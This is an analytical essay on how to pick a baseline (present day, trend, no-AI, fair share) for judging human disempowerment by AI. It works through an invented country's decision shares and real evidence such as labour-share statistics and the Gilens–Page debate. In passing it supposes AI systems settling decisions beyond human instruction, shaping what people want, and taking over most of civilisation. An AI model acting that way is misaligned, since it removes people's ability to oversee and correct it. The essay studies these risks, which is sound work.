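# Baselines for judging human disempowerment by AI: the present day, a world without AI, the historical trend, or a fair share

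## What a claim of lost influence compares

Human disempowerment is the loss, by some or all people, of influence over the decisions that shape their lives. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the term for the worry that, as AI systems take over work, administration and defence, what people want will have less and less effect on what happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, named the slow form of this. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit gives a reason to expect it: states need citizens who pay taxes and fight, and states that can do without them are less likely to be democratic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint, which people could reach while still numerous and materially prosperous.

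A claim that people are disempowered compares the influence they have with some other level of influence, just as calling a nurse underpaid compares her wage with another wage. The other wage might be what she earned last year, what a hospital across town pays, or what the work deserves. Two people can agree on exactly what she earns and still disagree about whether she is underpaid. Kabeer (2020), in *Three faces of agency in feminist economics*, makes a related point about empowerment. On her account, people who have always had a great deal of choice are powerful but not empowered, because they were never disempowered. She treats empowerment as a move out of an earlier condition in which people could not choose.

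Call the second level the baseline. The comparison is then a subtraction:

gap = actual influence − baseline

The gap is people's current influence minus the baseline, and a negative gap counts as disempowerment relative to that baseline. Suppose a village's boat crews make 35 of every 100 decisions about its harbour. If they made 50 a generation ago, the gap is 35 − 50 = −15, and they have lost influence. If their fair share is 30, the gap is 35 − 30 = +5, and they have slightly more than that share.

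### Domination, incapacitation, disenfranchisement

Influence over collective decisions is only one kind of power that people might lose to AI. Political theorists commonly distinguish power over others from power to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) presents Robert Dahl's definition as a classic example of power over others. On his definition, one person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something the second would not otherwise do. Hanna Pitkin equates power to do things with capacity, meaning anything that makes somebody able to do something. Some theorists treat power over others as one kind of capacity, the capacity to impose one's will. Pitkin and others think the two are different concepts and that it is a mistake to look for a single account of both.

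In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales uses the distinction to separate three senses of human disempowerment. The first, domination, is illegitimate power over somebody. He borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their good. The coach has power over the players, but it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. On the definition Bales adopts, AI systems that could direct people's actions without having to take their interests into account would dominate them, even if the systems never used that ability.

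Incapacitation is a loss of power to do things, especially to build a flourishing life: to get food and shelter, do something meaningful and form social ties. Disenfranchisement is the loss by humanity as a species of whatever influence it "would otherwise have" over the decisions that shape civilisation. The word ordinarily refers to losing the vote, but Bales uses it more broadly. In his sense, people could keep every vote and still be disenfranchised if votes no longer made much difference.

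Humanity can be largely disenfranchised without anyone being incapacitated. In a case Bales describes, people keep most of Earth's resources and live well there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People then have no say in most of what civilisation becomes. Some readers will deny that people who live so well are disempowered. Bales leaves the question somewhat open, because he thinks it is hard to separate from the question of how bad the situation is.

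He also argues that AI systems can gain power without people losing any. A gain for one side does imply a loss for the other when the power in question is domination, since nobody can dominate without someone being dominated, but this doesn't hold for the power to do things. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may grow rich and so become able to do more, and the patients become able to do more as well. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns this second kind, the resources and abilities that help with almost any goal. Concluding that people will lose power requires further premises, for instance that the systems acquire their resources by depriving people of them. A record of what AI systems have gained therefore cannot replace a measurement of how much power people still have.

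A negative gap also does not show that anything bad has happened. Bales contrasts a cruel dictator losing control of a society with a public losing democratic control. Both have less influence than before, but few people would regret the dictator's loss.

### An invented country, 2026 to 2046

The rest of the discussion uses an invented country so that the facts are not in dispute. Owners, who live mainly from the businesses, land and shares they hold, make up 5% of its adults, skilled employees 20%, and everyone else 75%. These numbers and those below are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and are not estimates for any real country or forecasts.

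| Group | Share of adults | Collective decisions it settles in 2026, of every 100 | The same in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 5% | 30 | 40 |
| Skilled employees | 20% | 40 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 75% | 30 | 25 |
| AI systems acting on no one's instructions | none | 0 | 15 |

Collective decisions here are those that bind or affect the whole country, such as laws, taxes, public works and very large investments. Each decision counts equally, so a tax reform counts as much as a bridge. This is crude, but weighting the decisions would add a second dispute to the one about baselines.

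The scenario concerns disenfranchisement. It leaves open whether people in 2046 have enough to eat or whether anyone orders them around, so readers can imagine any level of prosperity. Its one departure from Bales is that it divides people into groups, which makes shifts of influence between them visible. For Bales, disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a whole, and he notes that humanity would retain its influence even if a single human dictator decided everything on a whim. A measure of the whole species' influence would therefore miss any shift from some people to others. Bales mentions such shifts, including the possibility that a group of humans uses AI systems to seize power from the rest, but sets them aside in his paper.

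The shares are fractions of a fixed total, so one party's gain in the table is always another's loss. Power to do things does not generally work that way, as the example of the cancer researcher shows. Everyone in the country might be able to do far more in 2046 than in 2026 even if every figure in the table stayed the same.

### What it is to settle a decision

A group settles a decision if the outcome would have changed had the group wanted something else. Suppose the government builds a railway through a valley, and both the owners and everyone else want it. The government would have dropped the plan if the owners had opposed it, but would have built the railway even if everyone else had opposed it. The owners therefore settled the decision, although both groups got what they wanted.

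*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) quotes and discusses the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between power and luck. Power is the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction one desires. Luck is the probability of getting what one wants without trying. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will more often get the outcomes it wants, but this makes it luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful. The distinction matters for AI because people might like most of what autonomous systems decide for them, and a survey that found citizens satisfied would then not show who makes the decisions.

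Unlike Barry's definition of luck, the scenario's test depends on what a group wants, regardless of whether it tries to get it. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, held that capitalists are often "systematically lucky", meaning that governments serve their interests without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians simply by going about their business, because governments' electoral prospects depend heavily on how capitalists behave. The scenario's test is consistent with Lukes and Haglund's view on this point. If ministers would have decided differently had the owners wanted something else, the owners settled the decision, even if they made no effort to influence it.

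It also covers influence that works through other people. Ronald Dworkin's lecture on judicial review, *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), distinguishes political impact from influence. A person's impact is the difference they can make alone, by voting for one option over another. Their influence also includes the difference they can make by leading others to believe, vote or choose the same way. Someone rich enough to control a newspaper has the same impact as someone too poor to buy a copy, but far more influence. The table records influence, which is why 5% of adults can settle 30 of every 100 decisions in a country where each adult has one vote.

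For AI systems, the test is whose wishes they carry out. When a ministry has an AI system draft regulations to its instructions, the decision still belongs to whichever group could have got the ministry to give different instructions. The 15 decisions in the last row are only those that would have come out the same whatever any group of people had wanted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* similarly says that the existential concern arises when people permanently lose the means of revising the arrangements under which AI systems act, not whenever an AI system does a task that a person used to do.

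The first of two remaining simplifications is that each decision in the invented country depends on exactly one party. A real decision may have no such party. If a committee of three votes unanimously under majority rule, no member could have changed the result alone, so a test that credits only those who could have changed it would credit nobody. Abizadeh and Vetta (2024) point out that the classical measures of voting power rely on this kind of decisiveness, and they construct an alternative that also credits partial contributions. The scenario assumes the problem away, which is why its columns add up to 100.

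The second is that the test takes people's wishes as given. Lukes and Haglund insist that powerful actors shape what other people believe to be in their interest. They cite Thomas Frank's account of Kansas, where Republicans presented the repeal of the estate tax as help for small farmers, although the very rich stood to gain most from it. AI systems could do the same to a whole population. If they taught everyone else what to want, and the government then delivered it, the decision would count in the table as everyone else's. Bales considers such a case and declines to call it disenfranchisement, but he thinks it raises similar issues. A fuller measure would have to account for such cases.

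### Why the measure stays fixed

Other papers use different measures. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, looks at effects on a single user in a single conversation, such as a distorted view of reality, and explicitly separates these from any loss of capacity. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines human power as the capability to bring about whatever conditions a person might desire. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* scores the effective agency of humans from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). A person could do well on one of these measures and badly on another in the same year. If two analysts used different measures and different baselines, nobody could tell which difference had caused their disagreement.

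A small change to a measure can make it misleading. In 2046 everyone else settles 25 decisions, which is 25% of all decisions but about 29% of the 85 that people still settle (25 ÷ 85). The second figure leaves out the decisions that machines settle. Dworkin noticed the same problem in comparisons among citizens only, since private citizens under a totalitarian dictatorship all have equal political power, namely none. The shares in the scenario are therefore always shares of all collective decisions.

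Keeping the measure fixed makes it possible to change only the baseline and see how much a verdict depends on it. The measure is still not neutral. Lukes and Haglund doubt that any conception of power is free of moral and political commitments, and the test used here has some, such as taking people's existing wishes at face value.

The measure already relies on one counterfactual, which is what would have happened in this country, in this year, if a group had wanted something else. Some baselines add a second, which is how many decisions the group would have settled if history had gone differently. The table covers only the first kind, for 2026 and 2046.

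There are four baselines and one standard of a different type, a minimum level. The present-day baseline is the influence people have at a stated date, which in the scenario is 2026. The trend baseline is the influence people would have if some past trend had continued. The no-AI baseline is the influence people would have had at the same later date, here 2046, if nobody had introduced AI. The fair-share baseline, which some call an entitlement baseline, is the influence people ought to have under a stated theory of fairness. The minimum level is a fixed amount of influence below which people count as disempowered, whatever they had before.

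## Comparing with the present day

The simplest baseline is the influence people have now. For the invented country this means the 2026 figures, and the gaps follow by subtraction.

| Group | Decisions settled in 2026 | In 2046 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Skilled employees | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Everyone else | 30 | 25 | −5 |
| All people together | 100 | 85 | −15 |

By this baseline, skilled employees and everyone else, together 95% of adults, are disempowered, and owners are not. People as a whole settle 15 fewer decisions, because AI systems now settle those without anyone's instructions. The two losing groups together settle 25 fewer, because they also lost 10 to the owners.

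The present-day baseline takes the 2026 distribution of influence as given, which affects who looks worst off. Skilled employees lose four times as many decisions as everyone else, but in 2046 they still have three times as much influence per head. They settle one decision for each 1% of adults they make up, while everyone else settles one for each 3%.

### An argument that starts from now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues) relies on this baseline, though it never writes the comparison as a subtraction. It describes present-day economies, cultures and states as "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want, and argues that two kinds of pressure keep them that way. One is explicit, as when people vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. The other comes from these systems' dependence on human work and thought. States need taxpayers,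 soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, and about 60% of US national income goes to labour. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, so one that ruins its followers tends to disappear.

AI weakens the implicit pressure on firms and states to serve people, which comes from needing their work, because it can do that work instead. Firms and states that keep humans in their operations will lose ground to competitors that don't, so the replacement spreads even if nobody intends it. The explicit pressures then weaken too, since a union has little leverage over an employer who can replace its members with software. Kulveit and colleagues compare the outcome to rentier states, which live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

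They also argue that one system cannot easily make up for the failure of another. Suppose a government taxes the profits of AI firms and pays every citizen an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on them for revenue, which gives the state power over the people who were supposed to control it.

Each step of the argument describes a fall from the present level. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, while their share of influence shrinks. In the severe version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. The scenario's gaps correspond to relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment is closer to a fall below a minimum level, because someone who cannot get food is badly off whatever they had before.

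Kulveit and colleagues claim that today's systems are fairly aligned, but a footnote makes the claim much weaker. In it, they say they do not mean that the systems are just or completely satisfy people's preferences, only that some mechanisms now maintain "some degree of alignment" and that AI threatens those mechanisms. The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, goes a little further, warning in its abstract that AI may amplify "existing misalignments".

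The weaker claim, that people now have "some degree" of influence, is enough to predict the direction of change. If people have influence because systems need them, their influence should fall if that need goes away. But the claim leaves open how far it can fall, since a group that settles only 2 decisions can lose only 2. To call the prospect a catastrophe, one must show that people now have enough influence for its loss to be catastrophic, and "some degree" does not guarantee that.

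Another difficulty is that Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the satisfaction of what people want, which is different from influence. People can get what they want by luck, as Barry's distinction showed. The claim about implicit pressure gives a reason to think that today's governments would have to respond if their citizens' wishes changed, but it is a claim about mechanisms, with no measurement.

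*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, accepts much of the mechanism but disputes who loses. If human labour becomes worthless and AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Officials and company heads keep their formal authority, at least as long as their AI systems obey them. On this view, the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few people. The notes estimate that all humans losing out, with AI systems properly aligned, is roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

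Both sides of this dispute use the present as their baseline. They disagree about future levels of influence, particularly whether the owners will gain or lose. Each side is partly right in the scenario, since the owners gain 10 while AI systems take 15.

### Choosing the date

A comparison with the present needs a specific date, and the choice of date matters a great deal when things change quickly. Suppose a ministry gradually stops checking its AI systems during 2026, so that people settle 95 of every 100 of its decisions in January and 70 in December. If people settle 60 at the end of 2027, that is 35 fewer than in January 2026 but 10 fewer than in December 2026, so "compared with 2026" would not be precise enough.

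A baseline also depends on how it is measured. Suppose a ministry has an AI model judge who made each of its decisions. A later model might judge the same decisions differently, which would change the measured level of human control even if nothing in the ministry had changed. Anyone using the baseline would therefore need to keep the old records and have the new model judge them again.

In the scenario, the baseline date matters less because change is slower. Suppose skilled employees' influence falls evenly, by one decision a year. An analyst who takes 2026 as the baseline finds a gap of −20 in 2046, while one who takes 2036, when the employees settled 30 decisions, finds a gap of −10. The first would call this a collapse and the second might call it a decline, though they agree on every figure in the series. An early date seems preferable for detecting AI's effects, because a later baseline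 already includes some of them. But the earlier the date, the fewer measurements are likely to exist.

### Resetting the baseline

Suppose the country sets up an office to watch for disempowerment. Every five years it compares each group's influence with the level at the previous review, and it raises an alarm if any group has lost 6 points or more. The office follows its rules exactly, and this is what it finds for skilled employees:

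| Year | Decisions settled | Gap from the previous review | Gap from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 | – | – |
| 2031 | 35 | −5 | −5 |
| 2036 | 30 | −5 | −10 |
| 2041 | 25 | −5 | −15 |
| 2046 | 20 | −5 | −20 |

The alarm never sounds, although the group has lost half its influence. If the baseline had stayed fixed at 2026, the alarm would have sounded at the second review, in 2036. The office's rules would also allow the decline to continue below 20. At the same pace, skilled employees' influence would reach zero in 2066 without the alarm sounding.

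Lowering the threshold to 4 points would catch this decline, but not a slower one of 3 points every five years, which would still take all 40 points within 70 years. As long as the office keeps resetting the baseline, some pace of loss will go undetected at any threshold above zero. A very low threshold also produces false alarms, since nobody can measure influence to within a point.

Few people would design an office to keep moving its baseline forward, but this can easily happen by accident. A new government compares itself with the last one, and an annual report compares this year with last year. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as normal the fish stocks it found at the start of its career, so a long decline looks like a short one. Something similar could happen with human influence. Someone who turns 20 in 2046 was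 a baby when skilled employees settled 40 decisions, and may think 20 is normal.

Resetting the baseline is sometimes reasonable. If people in 2036 knowingly vote to hand some decisions to AI systems, it would be odd to treat those decisions as losses for ever. The office could allow for this by adjusting the 2026 figure only for changes that people have approved. It would then have to judge whether the approval was genuine, which is hard if the people giving it were already losing influence. The simplest protection is to publish both columns of gaps. Kulveit and colleagues want measures of how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and RAND, an American policy research organisation, likewise advises tracking decision-making over time, but either record would be far more useful if someone kept the first entry for comparison.

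### Was there much to lose?

Choosing a fixed date for the baseline does not show that the present is a good standard. One objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that the decline it predicts began before AI could have caused it. On this view, schools, news media and governments had already drifted from serving the public towards whatever was easiest to measure or most profitable. A society in that condition would adopt AI faster and notice the harm later. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The share of US adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, but literacy is not the same as influence. If the objection is right, people have less to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but they are also less able to prevent the loss.

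The best-known evidence that ordinary people already have little influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a proposed change in national policy. For each question they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they treated as a stand-in for economic elites. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and whether the change happened within four years.

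When Gilens and Page looked at the preferences of middle-income people alone, those preferences predicted policy quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64. The coefficient measures how strongly the chance of a policy change rises with a group's support for it. When they added affluent people and interest groups to the model, the coefficient for middle-income people fell to 0.03, while it was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and get what they want mostly when richer people want it too.

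This is close to the scenario's test of who settles a decision. If the result were right, the median American would have almost no influence to lose, so no AI system could disempower them much relative to the present day. That would be a problem for the present-day baseline, because on most views of democracy these people ought to have a great deal of influence.

Gilens and Page's result has not held up well. Bashir (2015) pointed out that the two income groups' preferences are so similar (a correlation of 0.78 even after corrections) that it is hard to separate their effects in a model. He simulated data in which middle-income people had a coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, and applied Gilens and Page's kind of analysis. In over 20% of the trials, the estimated influence of middle-income people was essentially zero. He also found that the middle-income group got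 its way 47% of the time on the 185 questions where the two groups were on opposite sides.

Gilens and Page replied that correlated predictors do not violate any assumption of their method and that Bashir's simulated data did not match theirs in the ways he claimed. They are right on the first point, since the textbook assumption rules out only perfect correlation. But Bashir has a case on precision, because high correlation does make separate effects hard to estimate precisely.

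The 47% figure is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because it measures how often people got what they wanted. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, a response to an earlier critique, Gilens distinguished a group's influence over policy from the match between its preferences and what the government does. Bashir himself reports that middle-income people more often favoured leaving things alone when the two groups disagreed. Most proposed changes fail, so people who prefer no change will often get their way even if nobody listens to them.

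The newest reply is *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, by the political scientist Peter Enns (2026). It is mainly about Gilens's other approach, which tries to find out whose view prevails by looking only at policies where the support of rich and poor differs by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this approach creates Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of data disappears in the combined data.

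For example, suppose that among policies the rich like more than the poor do, 40% pass when 20% of poor people are in favour and 50% pass when 60% are. Among policies the poor like more, suppose 25% pass when 40% of poor people are in favour and 35% pass when 80% are. Within each set, an extra 40 percentage points of support among the poor goes with an extra 10 points in the chance of passing. But the policies the rich prefer pass more often and have lower support among the poor. A single line fitted to all four cases therefore rises by only 2 points for the same 40 points of extra support, so poor people seem to have almost no effect.

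Gilens's data show much the same pattern. On the 723 policies where the two groups' preferences differ by a large margin, his method gives a coefficient of 0.02 for the poorest tenth percentile and 0.46 for the affluent. Once Enns allows for the higher passage rate of policies the rich prefer, the coefficients become 0.33 and 0.31. Enns also simulated a country where both groups had equal influence, and Gilens's method returned −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich.

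Enns also shows that we cannot conclude that policy responds to everybody equally. When he simulated a country where only the rich mattered, his corrected method still indicated that the poor had influence, because the two groups want such similar things. We therefore cannot tell from the data whose preferences the government follows. He considers the model in the 2014 paper inconclusive as well, because its results depend heavily on an estimate of survey error that nobody can check. He does find that policy follows the opinion of the public as a whole, with a coefficient of 3.11 against 2.37 for business groups, though the difference is not statistically significant.

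It is still unclear why policies favoured by the rich pass more often. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?* (2026), a blog exchange with Enns, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked whether the political conclusion really changes, since it still seems to him that rich people rule. Enns answered that people had taken the claim of zero influence literally, and that it matters whether politicians ignore most voters or only listen to some more than others. Both agree that the study cannot settle how much influence the very rich have. The 90th percentile in 2022 was a family income of a little over $155,000, which Enns notes is what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together, so these data include no group comparable to the owners of the invented country.

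So the claim that ordinary people have nothing left to lose is unproven. But this debate doesn't measure how much influence they have now. Its data end in 2002 and cover only proposals that pollsters chose to ask about. The implicit pressure that Kulveit and colleagues stress may work mostly on things that never reach a poll, such as whether a government keeps its workforce fed and educated.

### The reversal test

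Even if we could measure 2026 perfectly, someone could ask why that year should set the standard. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed a way to ask this question in *The Reversal Test* (2006), which addresses status quo bias, a preference for the existing state of affairs simply because it exists. They cite an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar as a reward and could then swap. About 90% kept the one they had been given.

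When someone objects to changing a quantity in one direction, Bostrom and Ord's test is to ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. Anyone who says yes needs to explain why the quantity is already at or near its best value. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord's example was human intelligence. Many people oppose drugs that would raise it and would also oppose lowering it, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present average were exactly right.

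In the invented country, everyone else's influence falls from 30 to 25. Most people who worry about disempowerment would welcome a rise to 35, or at least would not mourn it, so they pass the test. But this implies that they don't consider 30 the right amount, only the amount people had when measurement began. They object to the direction of change, which a present-day baseline is a reasonable way to record.

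It is harder to argue that a rise would also be bad. One group's share can rise only if another's falls, so someone might argue that 35 would be unfair to skilled employees. That may be a good argument, but it appeals to fairness rather than the present. A skilled employee who thinks 40 decisions for 20% of adults is about right would also have to appeal to fairness, and might find that uncomfortable.

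Bostrom and Ord add a second version for people who claim that a change in either direction would be bad. Suppose a temporary recession is about to cut everyone else's share of influence from 30 to 25, and the government prevents this by creating citizens' assemblies worth 5 points. When the recession ends, the share will rise to 35 if the assemblies remain. Anyone who would keep them at that point has a strong reason to think they would have been a good idea even without the recession.

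The test can't be applied directly to people as a whole, because in 2026 they settle 100 of 100 decisions and the number can't increase. We can instead consider whether people would want 15 decisions back if AI systems already settled them well. Someone who would is consistent in objecting to the loss, but someone who would leave things alone in either case is attached to the starting point. The notes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raise the possibility that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. If so, people settle too many decisions now.

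### Two replies on behalf of the present

Defenders of the present-day baseline can reply that the present has the great advantage of being observable. Researchers can study 2026 while it is happening, whereas they cannot look up how many decisions people would settle in a 2046 without AI. This is a good reason to collect data now. But the argument over Gilens and Page shows that influence is hard to observe. Their data were unusually rich and publicly available, yet after more than a decade researchers still cannot agree on how much influence an ordinary American had. Influence depends partly on what would have happened if people had wanted something else, so even a complete record of the present would not contain it. Researchers can directly observe traces of it, such as who votes, who owns what, how often AI systems draft decisions and who signs off on them. Kulveit and colleagues face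 the same difficulty in proposing their own measures, and they admit they lack "external reference points" for judging how well aligned most systems are.

The present day is easy to observe, but that only makes it a convenient baseline. A doctor can easily record a patient's weight at the first appointment and use it to spot later changes, but that weight may not be healthy.

The other reply is that people have built their lives around the influence they have. An engineer may have trained for ten years expecting engineers to have some say in how the country builds things. If she loses that say, she is harmed in a way that someone who never had it is not. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of argument, since they count transition costs among the legitimate reasons for preferring an existing state. This seems to me the better reply, because it explains why losing 20 points could be worse than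 never having had them.

This reply justifies less than a fixed baseline, however. Expectations protect the owners' 30 decisions as much as anyone else's, and they would also protect the dictator in Bales's example, who has built his life on being obeyed. Expectations also belong to particular people. By 2046 the engineer may have retired, and her successors will have chosen their careers knowing that engineers settle less than they used to. Most importantly, the harm from disappointed expectations depends on how fast influence is lost. If it disappears in a year, almost everyone has planned on keeping it, but over forty years people adjust, and at each point they have lost very little that they were still counting on. The reply is therefore strongest against a sudden takeover and weakest against the slow decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

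## Comparing with the historical trend

A slow decline may have begun before AI could have caused it. A trend baseline allows for this by extending the path that influence was already on, rather than holding it at the 2026 level. Anyone building one has to choose a series of past measurements, a starting year and a curve. The simplest curve is a straight line through the starting year and the present, continued at the same slope:

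baseline in 2046 = level in 2026 + 20 × (level in 2026 − level in starting year) ÷ (years between them)

Suppose the invented country has records for 2006, when owners settled 20 of every 100 decisions, skilled employees 34 and everyone else 46. By 2026, the number settled by everyone else had fallen by 16, to 30. If that trend continues in a straight line, the number will fall by another 16, to 14, by 2046.

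| Group | 2006 | 2026 | Line extended to 2046 | Actual 2046 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Skilled employees | 34 | 40 | 46 | 20 | −26 |
| Everyone else | 46 | 30 | 14 | 25 | +11 |
| All people together | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85 | −15 |

By this baseline only skilled employees are disempowered. Owners gained 10 decisions, but the trend line already included that gain. Everyone else is 11 ahead of the trend because their decline slowed, although they settle fewer decisions than in 2026 and little more than half as many as in 2006.

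Now suppose an archivist finds records for 1986, when the shares were 32, 42 and 26. The shares for 2006, 2026 and 2046 stay the same, but the trend line can start in 1986 instead of 2006.

| Group | 1986 | 2026 | Line extended to 2046 | Actual 2046 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 32 | 30 | 29 | 40 | +11 |
| Skilled employees | 42 | 40 | 39 | 20 | −19 |
| Everyone else | 26 | 30 | 32 | 25 | −7 |
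| All people together | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85 | −15 |

Everyone else is now disempowered too. Their influence rose from 26 to 46 and then fell to 30, so the trend is steeply down if measured from the peak and gently up if measured from before it. Someone who wanted to show that ordinary people had done well out of AI could start in 2006, and someone arguing the opposite could start in 1986, without either misstating a figure.

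Fitting the best straight line to all three dates still involves choosing a starting date, in this case 1986, when the records start. For everyone else, the fitted line gives 38 in 2046 and a gap of −13, which is worse than either of the other results. But the line also gives 36 for 2026, when the group settled 30, so nearly half of the gap existed before the period under study began.

The baseline also depends on the curve used to extend the trend. Owners' influence grew by half between 2006 and 2026. If the analyst assumes that it will grow by half again, the baseline is 45, and owners with 40 decisions count as disempowered even though they have gained 10. The same rule gives skilled employees 47 and everyone else 20, for a total of 112 decisions out of 100. Straight lines keep the total at 100 but eventually reach impossible values. The line from 2006 takes everyone else below zero after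 2063.

The gap for all people together is −15 in both tables, as it was with the present-day baseline. People settled every decision in 1986, 2006 and 2026, so any trend line through those totals is flat at 100. The starting year affects only how the loss is split among groups of people.

### Labour's share of US income

No country records who makes its decisions, so a baseline built on real trend data has to use a plausible proxy for influence. One candidate is labour's share of income, the part of a country's output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Workers have more leverage over employers and governments when their work makes up much of the economy, though labour's share doesn't directly measure who makes decisions.

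Kulveit and colleagues write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the US labour share has stayed "remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century", and note that the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed this stability among his "stylized facts" about growth. They use the figure to describe today's economy, but it also implies a flat trend baseline, against which a large fall would be something new.

The latest official figure is well below 60%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share of the nonfarm business sector at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. An earlier table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics has 65.9% for the third quarter of 1947, 63.4% for the same quarter of 2000 and 58.4% for 2016. Suppose the share turns out to be 47% in 2046 (an invented figure). Extending a line from each of these dates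 through 2026 gives the following:

| Baseline | Share at the start | Level in 2046 | Gap if the share is 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 60% | – | 60.0% | −13.0 |
| Line from 1947 | 65.9% | 49.7% | −2.7 |
| Line from 2000 | 63.4% | 45.0% | +2.0 |
| Line from 2016 | 58.4% | 42.2% | +4.8 |

Workers in 2046 are therefore far behind, slightly behind or ahead, depending on the baseline. Starting the trend in the second quarter of 2000 instead of the first also moves the 2046 baseline by about a percentage point, because the share fell from 63.9% to 62.5% between the two quarters.

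Revisions to recent figures also affect the trend line. GDN Online reported a share of 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026, and Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) gave 52.8%. The Bureau now describes 53.0% as the lowest on record, so it must have raised the second-quarter figure, and it plans to publish a revised third-quarter release in December. Such revisions move the baseline more when the line covers fewer years. Raising the 2026 figure by 0.2 points raises the 2046 baseline by 0.25 points if the line starts in 1947, but by 0.6 points if it starts in 2016. The older figures seem more settled, since Popular Information still gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000.

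Whether labour's share has declined at all also depends on the data series. Kulveit and colleagues appear to have taken their figure from the Penn World Table, an international dataset. FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, publishes this series as *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*. It starts only in 1950, when the share is 62.8%, and shows 64.0% in 2001 and 56.8% in 2023. "Around 60%" is accurate to within five points throughout, but the series covers 74 years, not a century, and most of the fall comes after 2001. Extending a straight line from the 1950 value through the 2023 value gives 54.9% in 2046, while starting the line in 2001 gives 49.3%.

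A measure that Kulveit and colleagues don't cite gives better support to the claim of long stability. In FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, employees' pay was 49.5% of the total in 1929 and 50.9% in 2025, the latest year. But this series leaves out the self-employed, so it goes up when a farmer or shopkeeper gives up the business and takes a job. The economist Dean Baker also finds no downward trend. He looks only at corporations and subtracts the wear on buildings and equipment from their output, and finds that workers' share was 67.7% in 1947 and 67.8% in 2023. Yet in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, workers' share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.3% in 2024.

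Part of the disagreement comes from self-employed people, whose income economists struggle to divide into pay and profit. In its main measure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that their hourly pay is the same as that of employees in their sector. Baker's figures avoid the problem by excluding unincorporated businesses, but this also excludes many workers. No series is obviously the correct one for judging how much leverage workers have.

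AI may also have already affected the recent data. In a report for S&P Global, Scheid (2026) attributes the latest fall at least partly to companies adopting AI. If that is right, a line that ends in 2026 counts some of AI's effect as normal. A line from 2000 to 2016 avoids this. It reaches 49.0% in 2046 instead of 45.0%, which puts workers with 47% 2 points behind the trend instead of 2 points ahead. But most of the decline must have other causes, since much of it happened before 2016. GDN Online mentions weaker unions, the move of manufacturing abroad and automation. Separating the effects of these causes from those of AI would require an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which the trend line doesn't provide.

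### Democracy for the average person

Data on political institutions measure influence over collective decisions more closely. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate countries and combines the ratings into a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1. The index covers the quality of elections, basic freedoms, the rule of law and checks on the government. V-Dem weights countries by population to describe the average person rather than the average country.

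*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that this average peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has since fallen by 30%. That puts it at about 0.27, roughly its 1978 level. A straight line from 1978 to 2025 is therefore flat and gives 0.27 for 2046, while a line from 2003 to 2025 gives about 0.16. If the true figure in 2046 were 0.22, the average person would have less democracy than the first line projected but more than the second.

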